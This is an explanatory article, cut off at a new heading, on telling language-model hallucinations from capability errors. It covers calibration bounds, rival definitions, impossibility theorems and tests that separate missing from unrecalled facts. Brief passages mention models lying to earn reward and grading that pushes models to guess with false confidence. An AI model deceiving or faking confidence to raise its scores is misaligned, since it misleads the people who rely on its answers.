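# Telling hallucinations from capability errors in language models

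## What separates a hallucination from a capability error?

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, presents as fact with no sign of uncertainty. A capability error is a wrong answer to a question that the model has not reliably answered correctly under any prompt, settings or amount of working-out that people have tried. One answer can be both, because the first term describes what the model asserted and the second describes what it was able to do. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a fix. A model that guessed at a date needs a different fix from a model that cannot multiply, even though their wrong answers look much the same.

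### Three wrong answers

The standard example of a hallucination is a wrong birthday for an obscure person. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Suppose someone asks a model without a calculator for the product of two 12-digit numbers. The answer has 23 or 24 digits, and the school method takes 144 single-digit multiplications plus carrying. The model immediately gives a number that is about the right size but has several wrong digits. Such errors are hard to spot by eye. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on much shorter products, at most three digits by four. They found that the wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B,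 missed the true value by only 1.1% on average.

In the last example, a user asks for today's exchange rate between the dollar and the euro, and a model without access to search gives a figure to four decimal places. That figure may be close, since rates often move slowly, but today's rate did not exist when the model's training ended.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. Llama 3, as Bolton and colleagues note, encodes whole numbers of up to three digits as one token, while the Qwen models encode each digit separately. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software around it then picks one, usually by a random draw from those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Šekrst (2026) explains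 in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that the most probable tokens are nearly always picked at low temperatures, while less probable ones are picked more often at higher temperatures. Because of sampling, a model asked the same question about one person's birthday can give three different dates.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text, so that its probabilities match how that text continues. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance with human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and, ideally, states fewer falsehoods. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and the facts those weights come to hold are its parametric knowledge. Without search, the model has to draw a birthday from this knowledge unless the prompt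 contains it.

A model does a fixed amount of computation, a single pass, for each token. On a harder problem, it can write intermediate text before the final answer, which gives it more passes and somewhere to store partial results. Researchers call this thinking, or chain of thought. The model may also be able to call outside programs, known as tools, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine.

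Calibration is agreement between the probability a model gives to answers and how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the comparison with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A well-calibrated model can still produce a flat falsehood. It can spread its probability over dozens of dates, which accurately reflects its uncertainty, and the software will still pick one and print it without mentioning that uncertainty.

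### Two questions about one answer

Given a wrong answer, a tester can ask whether the model asserted a falsehood as fact and whether this setup could have answered correctly. A setup is the model together with its prompt, thinking budget, tools and the software that connects them. The prompt and the amount of thinking are part of the setup, but testers also vary them when judging capability. In practice, the tester fixes limits, such as no tools and a maximum number of thinking tokens, and then tries different wordings, sampling settings and lengths of thinking within them. If nothing within those limits reliably gives the right answer, the error is a capability error for that setup.

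| | The setup can reliably give the right answer | The setup cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The model states a falsehood as fact | Hallucination only: a wrong birthday from a model that reliably gives the right one once someone rewords the question | Hallucination and capability error: a birthday absent from the weights; a 12-digit product from a small model that answers at once; today's exchange rate without search |
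| The model gives a wrong answer and signals doubt | Neither: a tentative wrong birthday from a model that normally recalls the date | Capability error only: a rough product offered as an estimate; a guess at today's rate, marked as a guess |

All three examples can fall in the top-right cell, which is much of the reason people confuse the two kinds of error. The exchange rate is the clearest case. The product belongs there only for some models. An outside observer can't tell at a glance whether the birthday does, because the date may be missing from the weights, or it may be stored there but the model fails to retrieve it. An outright "I don't know" does not belong in the table because it is not a wrong answer, although it still leaves the person asking without the date.

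Whether a model hallucinates is independent of how capable it is. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates but can do almost nothing. It has a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to anything they don't cover.

There is some evidence from real models too. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions to 14 models with search and thinking switched off. The questions, which the models should be unable to answer, concerned invented entities, events after the end of training, very obscure facts, and values missing from a supplied document. The composite score rewards abstaining or hedging, avoiding flat falsehoods, and stating confidence that tracks correctness. Scores ran from 0.31 to 0.81, although the same models came close to full marks on a test of extracting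 information from a document. That test is easy, so the comparison rules out only the possibility that the low scorers could not find an answer in front of them. The models may still have differed in how much they had stored about the obscure facts. Still, models with the same basic competence differ a great deal in how often they make things up.

### Capability relative to a setup

Multiplication shows why the claim "the model can't do this" is incomplete without a description of the setup. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models a bare multiplication prompt and at most ten new tokens, which left no room to reason before answering. The most accurate model got 60.8% of 16,991 problems right, and most of those problems were no harder than two digits by two. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right at three digits by three, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 0.8% right at three by four. Models in setups like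 these have no realistic chance of computing a 12-digit product.

A larger thinking budget can change whether an error counts as a capability error. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), no model scored above 60% on multiplication without thinking, and scores improved only when models were allowed many thinking tokens. The models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

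Access to tools can also change whether a model gets a task right. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on adding pairs of random numbers from 1 to 100 digits long, with 100 problems at each length. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code. Several other prompts were also tested, and none helped much. A claim that a model can't do a task needs this sort of check, though the check can never be complete, because an untried wording might work.

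The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and what models can do has changed since. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 217 of the 220 long-arithmetic problems in *Sketchpad* (2026). Its three errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, and it made none on products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. So a wrong 12-digit product from GPT-6.1 Sol would most likely be a slip. The same wrong product from a small model answering in one go is a capability error, so a reader can't distinguish the two from the digits alone.

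### Rival definitions of hallucination

Researchers disagree, sometimes substantively, about what counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarisation might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the passage, while a specialist in question answering might not, because the reply is true.

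The summarisation view is the older one. The term "hallucination" entered work on text generation through machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Surveys then divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source doesn't cover. In Šekrst's example, a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source doesn't mention, that hallucination is extrinsic and may well be true. This scheme hardly applies to questions about a birthday or an exchange rate, where there is no source text to contradict.

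As chatbots began to answer questions from their weights, people began to judge the answers against the world instead of a source text, and "hallucination" came to mean fluent content that is factually wrong. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, still separates hallucination from factuality and judges extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates them, treating factuality as something checked against an outside authority and hallucination as a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use. If a model accurately learned a now outdated exchange rate from its training text and gives it as today's rate, the answer is false but faithful to that text, so on this view it would seem to be a factual error and not a hallucination.

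Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination broadly, as a plausible falsehood. They include miscounting how often a letter appears in a word, an error that has nothing to do with missing facts. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer to a multiplication problem would also count. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes further and lists logical fallacies as a category of hallucination, alongside factual errors and unfaithfulness to a source.

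Others include confidence in the definition. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes hallucinations as inaccurate statements in a highly confident tone. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for defining hallucination as "confident incorrectness", because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. Any response that does not explicitly express uncertainty counts as confident, so this definition and the broad one will usually cover the same answers. They differ on hedged errors, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 March", which Kim and colleagues class as expressed uncertainty.

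Another group would classify errors by mechanism. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues study answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They call these answers confabulations, and the three birthdays fit this description well. They set aside errors learned from bad data, lies in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning, and think it unhelpful to group these with confabulations. Kim and colleagues (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers) use the same word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists under every rewording.

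Liu and colleagues try to bring the camps together. Before calling anything a hallucination, they argue, one must name a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. An output *y* to an input *x* then hallucinates if at least one claim *c* among the claims *C(y)* that it makes to the user comes out false:

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

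This works for the Sherlock Holmes case, because the two specialists have chosen different worlds. They also want it to separate hallucination, a wrong picture of the world, from planning errors and from cases where training has pushed an uncertain model into sounding sure. It does this less well, because a model that has been pushed into sounding sure also makes a false claim, so the formula counts it as a hallucination. The distinction they want depends on causes inside the model, but the formula only compares the output with the truth.

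### What the literature has measured

Kim and colleagues also surveyed how researchers use the term in all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 35% define hallucination as confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error regardless of confidence, 21% as unfaithfulness to a given text, and 4% as inconsistency within a response. Only 23% treat detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating a model's uncertainty.

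Before showing them any hypothesis, they then surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. Asked what matters most in classifying hallucinations, 19 of the 24 picked whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has.

These numbers deserve some caution because twenty-four people is a small sample and the auditors advocate one of the definitions they were counting. The 23% is also roughly a lower bound, because papers that define hallucination by faithfulness or consistency dropped out of the count before that question came up. Some of the sorting is debatable too. For example, *HalluLens* appears under "any factual error", although it aims to separate hallucination from factuality. Still, no plausible re-sorting would produce a consensus. Two papers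 that each report a 30% fall in hallucinations may have measured different things, and the rate in one of them could have fallen because the model hedges more, even if it can't answer any more questions.

### A fact absent from training

The hardest errors to classify under any scheme involve facts that never appeared in the training data, such as a birthday that no web page mentions. One side calls these errors hallucinations because the model could have abstained, and there is decent evidence that it often could. Kim and colleagues tested two mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. Of the questions the models got wrong, 36% drew confident errors that no rewording or change of sampling corrected. Adding an instruction that invited the models to admit ignorance cut that share to 4%, almost entirely because they expressed uncertainty instead.

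The other side calls it a capability error, because only retrieval or further training could supply the date. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a software agent whose picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent will admit that it is unsure how to go on, which avoids the falsehood but still leaves the form unsubmitted.

The disagreement is over whether "I don't know" counts as a correct answer. In the formal model of Kalai and colleagues it does, because the valid responses to a birthday question are the true date and an admission of ignorance. A language model therefore always has a valid answer available, and a fabricated date is a failure to choose it. If a grader accepts only the date, a language model that lacks the fact can be right only by luck, whatever the wording or amount of thinking. Both descriptions are accurate, and the fabricated date belongs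 in the top right cell of the table. However, nobody can confirm from the outside that the fact was absent rather than stored but out of reach, and the choice of remedy depends on which it was.

### Remedies by cause

If the model's weights don't contain the birthday, more training data or a search tool can supply it. If they do, the problem is recall, and rewording the prompt may be enough. The exchange rate requires search because training data soon goes out of date. For the multiplication, a small model might need more thinking or a calculator. Kalai and colleagues point out that search may not fix a miscalculation, and a calculator won't help with a birthday. Abstaining prevents all of these false answers but leaves the question unanswered.

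Researchers can pick the wrong remedy if they don't check whether rephrasing the question removes the errors. In Kim and colleagues' audit of 91 papers, 15% concluded that their errors called for outside knowledge or retraining, and most of those (11% of the total) had never checked this.

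## Why do models state falsehoods about rare or unseen facts?

A model can learn from its training data which dates are valid birthdays, but not the birthday of someone the data never mention, because nothing about a name determines the date. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call this kind of information arbitrary and give the example of a sentence about who ate what, where and when. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" makes a good prediction, but a model that writes a whole sentence of this kind, with a name, a café and a day, has almost certainly made it up. They proved that a model that predicts text well must produce such falsehoods at a rate that depends largely on how often facts recur in its training data.

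### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala start from Alan Turing's method, published by I. J. Good in 1953, for estimating the chance that the next item collected will be new. The estimate is the share of the sample that appeared exactly once. For example, if a collection has 1,000 notices that each state one person's birthday, and 200 of them concern people who appear nowhere else in it, the chance that the next notice concerns someone new is estimated at about 20%. Statisticians call the true value of this chance the missing mass. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises the reasoning by saying that a sample with more unique items leaves a greater chance of unseen items in later samples.

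If a model trained on those notices writes new ones that reproduce the statistics of the originals, about 20% of them will concern people it has no data on. For each of these people, the model has no evidence for any one of the 365 possible birthdays over another, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

The condition in that argument is calibration, in a form that Kalai and Vempala adapted to generated text. Take all the statements that a model produces with the same probability, say one in a million each. The model is calibrated if real text also contains those statements at an average rate of one in a million. For a set of arbitrary facts, they showed that with at least 99% probability

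$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of training facts that appear exactly once and *n* is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for modern training sets. The one before it is tiny for meals, since the false combinations of person, food, place and time vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays it isn't. Each true date has only 364 false rivals, so the term comes to 300/364, or about 0.82, and the bound is empty for any realistic share of one-off facts. A later theorem repairs this.

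Most of the assumptions make the model's task easier. Every training statement is true, the world never changes, and there are no prompts, which could lead the model into unfamiliar contexts. Relaxing these assumptions should only add errors. However, the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true after training makes the task harder. It fails for people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model can learn the habit and will then make fewer false statements about their lunches.

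Some facts can appear only once even in a training set the size of the web, because developers try to remove duplicates and because, in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows. Kalai and Vempala mention the notes of public meetings, which contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats.

The bound gives different predictions for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about meals appear once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the meals it describes. References to academic papers recur on CVs, institutional pages and indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models have invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason. There is also no statistical reason for a model to get systematic matters wrong, such as whether 572 is smaller than 120,523,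 because it can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala note that people often class such mistakes as reasoning or arithmetic errors, not hallucinations.

Almost every 12-digit product is missing from the training data, but unlike unseen birthdays, these products all follow from one rule. A wrong product therefore needs an explanation other than its absence from the data.

### From writing statements to judging them

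Kalai and colleagues reached a more general result in 2025 by comparing two tasks, generating text and judging whether a given text is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn at the rates at which they occur in training text, and half are falsehoods picked at random from a set *E* of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test without further training. The tester labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and invalid otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items mislabelled ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err is the probability that the model generates an error when it writes, then

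$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures calibration at this one threshold. It is the gap between how often the model's own output clears the threshold and how often training text does.

This holds for both ways of mislabelling an item. A falsehood labelled valid has a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|, so if a tenth of all falsehoods are above the threshold, the model must generate falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. A truth labelled invalid has a probability at or below the threshold. If such truths make up a tenth of training text, calibration requires that about a tenth of the model's output also be at or below the threshold. Truths can make up little of that tenth when falsehoods far outnumber them, so most of it is false. The factor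 of 2 arises because each way of mislabelling affects only half of the test.

For an unseen birthday, the model can only guess whether an example is valid, so it mislabels about half the examples and the bound on its error rate approaches 1. Grammar and spelling are different because valid and invalid examples are easy to tell apart. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, adds the example of country capitals, which recur throughout the training data and which models rarely get wrong.

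### The bound for birthdays

Kalai and Vempala had left out prompts and the option of replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues include both. In their model, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other prompt, and the training data may contain any number of admissions of ignorance, which count as valid. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on such data satisfies

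$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The symbols are as follows.

- err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, over prompts that occur as often as they do in training.
- *N* is the number of training examples, each a prompt with a response.
- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by *N*.
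- $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt *c*, and the minimum is over all prompts.
- δ is the calibration gap, with the threshold now at $1/\min_c |E_c|$.

Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, of which 20% concern a person who appears only once. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, which makes the third term (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. For a perfectly calibrated model, δ is 0, and

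$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - 0 \approx 0.18$$

The bound is weaker with less data. At the same singleton rate, it falls to about 0.08 with a million examples and is no longer positive below roughly 330,000. It is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, where the second term is 2 because each prompt has only one wrong answer.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses the fact that training can't depend on the birthdays of people missing from the data. It can therefore treat those birthdays as if they were picked only after training had finished. However the model then labels the possible dates, it will mislabel half the test items on average. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that nearly meets the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen, and for unseen people it abstains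 as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the birthday example, its error rate is at most about 0.201, so the true minimum for a calibrated model lies between 0.18 and 0.201.

That learner is right about everyone who appears once in the training data, and all its errors concern people who don't appear. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect base models (those fresh from pretraining) to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is often misread as a claim about the people who appear once, but the singleton rate matters because it estimates how many people don't appear at all. Real models have finite capacity and may well fail to store or recall a fact they saw once, but those errors come on top of the ones in the theorem.

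### Calibration before and after post-training

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives lower probability to the text that actually occurs. If a model produces outputs above the threshold too often, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, reduces the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the penalty changes under this adjustment at a rate of exactly δ. A model flexible enough to make the adjustment will therefore keep improving until δ is close to zero.

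This condition is weak, because even a useless model that gives every string equal probability has a δ of zero. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't help, because a calibrated learner copies how often people say "I don't know", and what people don't know is a poor guide to which facts the model lacks.

After post-training, a model can avoid these errors by abstaining. In the birthday example, setting err to zero in the inequality requires a δ of at least 0.18. A model that always abstains on unseen birthdays is therefore badly calibrated in this sense, because it abstains far more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that models after post-training "should be poorly calibrated". This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities from which the model samples its output, so a model can depart from the statistics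 of its training text and still report its confidence accurately.

Some evidence suggests that post-training does have this effect. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the stage that adjusts a model to earn higher scores for its answers. However, OpenAI measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this differs from the calibration in their theorem. A model can also lose calibration without producing fewer falsehoods. If graders penalise "I don't know" as heavily as an error, a model learns to guess with more confidence, a problem that Vempala described in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues. This raises the model's δ and weakens the lower bound, but the model invents just as many birthdays.

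### Changing how often facts recur

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data they controlled. They first used bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each statement in the data listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, taken from the film database IMDb. They varied how often statements recurred, trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 more. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% rate is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

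They then fine-tuned (further trained) four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The share of biographies that appeared only once in the training data ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower shares led to fewer hallucinations and faster learning.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately disturbed calibration while holding the share of one-off facts fixed. In one T5-small run with that share at 27.65%, they trained normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Hallucination dropped by about 40%. They suggest that the repetition makes the model overconfident about some true biographies, so it samples less often from the uncertain region where truths and plausible falsehoods look the same.

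This challenges the usual practice of removing duplicates from training data, although the 40% result makes the case look stronger than it is. Repeating examples at the stage that helped the T5 models increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, which share their basic design with most current chatbots. The GPT-2 models benefited only from early repetition, by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages did not help either family.

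Miao and Kearns counted hallucinations in text that the models wrote freely, and a model can lower that count by writing more often about the people it remembers best. When they prompted T5-small for specific details, its accuracy was about the same as before the repetition, while a model trained normally kept improving. So the repetition reduced falsehoods without adding knowledge. Miao and Kearns warn that repetition may also bias a model towards the repeated facts, and they leave open whether it would harm skills that depend on a rule, such as arithmetic.

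### Errors with other causes

Kalai and colleagues treat arbitrary facts as only one source of error. Anything that makes valid statements hard to tell from invalid ones raises $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, which in turn raises the bound on generated errors.

Sometimes a model makes errors because it can't represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. If both sentences are equally common and the only endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time. More examples wouldn't help, but a model that used earlier words would. Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting errors in the same category.

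The answers to other questions are too hard to compute. No one knows an efficient way to decrypt a message in a well-designed cipher without the key, and a larger model doesn't change that. A wrong decryption is therefore a capability error, though "I don't know" is still a valid reply.

An unfamiliar prompt can also cause an error in a model that has the knowledge to answer correctly. Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, some models answer lead, perhaps because their training data contain few questions of this kind. Finally, the training data may be wrong. A model that repeats a conspiracy theory from its training text has learned the text accurately. Post-training removes some of these errors.

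These distinctions help in choosing a remedy, but the inequality doesn't show which cause applies, because it uses a single misclassification rate to which all the causes contribute. Kalai and colleagues could separate the causes because they built each example around a known one. But a tester looking at a wrong answer from a commercial model usually has neither the training data nor a list of what the model can represent.

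### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define hallucination broadly, as any difference between a model's output and the single correct output that a "ground truth" function assigns to the input. Their proof adapts Cantor's diagonal argument. They list every model, at every stage of its training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂, ... and every possible question as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, .... They then define the correct answer to each question *sᵢ* as something other than the answer *hᵢ* gives, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. A variant of the proof makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

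Xu and colleagues soundly prove that for any model there is some computable function it gets wrong, but they construct that function to contradict the model. The proof doesn't show that a model must fail on the functions people care about. Errors about birthdays, for example, aren't inevitable, since a large enough table could hold the birthday of everyone alive. Their practical examples are hard computations, such as listing every string of length *n* over two letters, which for *n* = 20 is more than a million strings. Failures on such tasks are primarily capability errors.

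Kalai and Vempala say their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues restrict the claim of inevitability to base models, and give the counterexample of a system that answers only from its database and calculator. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model with outside knowledge or tools. But they maintain that a model which answers any question beyond its training data will be wrong in some possible world.

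The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Xu and colleagues showed that no model can compute everything, and Kalai and colleagues showed that a calibrated model will invent arbitrary facts at a predictable rate. Neither result rules out a useful model that answers many questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Hallucination is inevitable only for a system that must always give an answer.

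Unavoidable errors may still be rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible (2025)* accepts the diagonal argument but concludes that hallucinations can be made statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough. A model could then be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but almost nobody would ever type them.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi and Wei (2026) study how often a language-generating algorithm must make errors. The algorithm sees example strings from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm can succeed after finitely many errors if the candidate languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. For larger collections, Panigrahi and Wei allow errors to continue forever at a limited rate, and prove that raising this limit lets algorithms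 handle strictly more collections. These languages are abstract sets of strings, so the result doesn't predict how often a chatbot will misstate facts such as birthdays.

Another impossibility theorem concerns how a model combines what it has stored. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge. When they compete over the same fact, no rule for combining them can at once be truthful, use every relevant component, give the best available answer and avoid creating confidence that the components didn't supply. Despite the title, Karpowicz says this doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail. The theorem is mainly about unsupported confidence rather than falsehood, since the excess confidence can also accompany a correct answer.

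### Can a model escape by giving up calibration?

Even if calibration forces a model to hallucinate, poor calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that truths are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, an innovative model almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

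Suppose that at most *K* statements are true and that |*U*| statements are unseen. Since the unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most *K*/|*U*|, so any unseen statement the model produces is false with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|. If *K*/|*U*| is one in a million, then with 99% confidence at least 99.99% of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. This holds whether the model spreads that probability over many statements or puts it all on one.

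Post-training can therefore stop a model from inventing dates by making it abstain on unseen birthdays, even though this makes it miscalibrated. Miscalibration through overconfidence doesn't help, because the model still asserts new statements about those birthdays. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound closes this gap because it depends only on how much probability the model gives to unseen statements, not on the size of the training set.

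Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews and found that the rate of new statements closely tracked the rate of hallucination. But the human and AI judges decided only whether each text could pass as a review, which tests fluency more than truth. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is also far too strong outside arbitrary facts. It holds fairly well for strangers' birthdays, but it fails for sums because a model that has learned to add can produce true sums it has not seen.

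Das and Srivastava suggest that a model could keep producing new statements while hallucinating less if someone checked its outputs and adjusted it accordingly. This feedback would give the model information about which unseen statements are true, which the theorem assumes it lacks.

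## How can a missing fact be told from one the model fails to recall?

When a model gets a person's birthday wrong, the error doesn't show whether the right date is stored in its weights. Researchers call storing a fact in the weights "encoding" and retrieving it "recall". They have no reliable way to find a fact by inspecting billions of weights, so they ask the model for it in several ways. If the model answers correctly under some condition, they conclude that it had stored the fact. Three groups have built tests on this principle. The tests differ in what they vary and how many right answers they require, and the results depend heavily on both choices.

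### Errors made despite the knowledge

The simplest test is to repeat the question. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question five times. They treated the correct answer as unknown to the model if it never appeared, as one of several candidates if it appeared one to three times, and as known if it appeared four or five times. They then looked for known facts that the model got wrong after reading a few false examples, such as a claim that the element with the symbol H is helium.

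Later that year, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues tightened this test and named the two kinds of error in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024). An HK− error is a hallucination about a fact the model lacks, and an HK+ error is one about a fact it has. To label a question, they show the model three sample questions with correct answers, ask the question, and collect six answers. They generate one by taking the most probable token at each step and sample the other five at a moderate temperature. If none of the six is right, the error is HK−. If all six are right, they count the fact as known and ask again with a different prompt, and a wrong answer is then HK+. They leave out questions with one to five right answers.

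Four kinds of prompt led three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights to give wrong answers on between 4% and 24% of known facts. The first kind demanded accuracy, in variations on "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise". The second was written in the voice of an invented persona who wanted help with hard questions. The third contained typos and described a student called Bob who only needed to pass a test, and the fourth included three false sample answers. The false samples caused the most errors (11–24%), but even the demand for accuracy caused errors on 4–12% of known facts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had consistently named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it named the Arctic fox after such a demand.

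The demand for accuracy may not be the only cause. The prompts that included it had one sample question where the original prompt had three, so the models also had less of a pattern to follow. Either way, a harmless change of prompt was enough to make the model stop giving a fact it had just given six times out of six.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on the same three models in *HACK*, replacing the false samples with prompts that resemble ordinary requests. The models made HK+ errors on 4–14% of known facts. HK− errors were much more common. The models failed all six attempts on about 30% of questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and about 62% from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. They got some but not all attempts right on only 3–5% of questions, so excluding those questions removes little data.

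The labels are useful only if they predict which remedy will work. In the 2024 study, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9–51% of HK+ errors but only 1–3% of HK− errors. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, since the model has already answered HK+ questions correctly under another prompt.

Steering is a more independent check. For *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on right and wrong answers, averaged each set, and added the difference between the averages to the model's activity while it answered. This pushes the model towards truthful answers without supplying any facts. On TriviaQA it corrected 13–21% of HK+ errors and 5–7% of HK− errors. If the model had stored nothing about the HK− questions, steering should have corrected almost none of those errors, so some of the HK−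 labels are probably wrong.

A list of HK+ questions for one model is of little use for another. On TriviaQA, the facts that any two of the models knew overlapped by about 80% (facts both knew as a share of facts either knew). But among the facts both knew, the HK+ errors overlapped by only 9–16% in *HACK*. A tester therefore has to label each model separately, and again after an update.

### Facts in their original context

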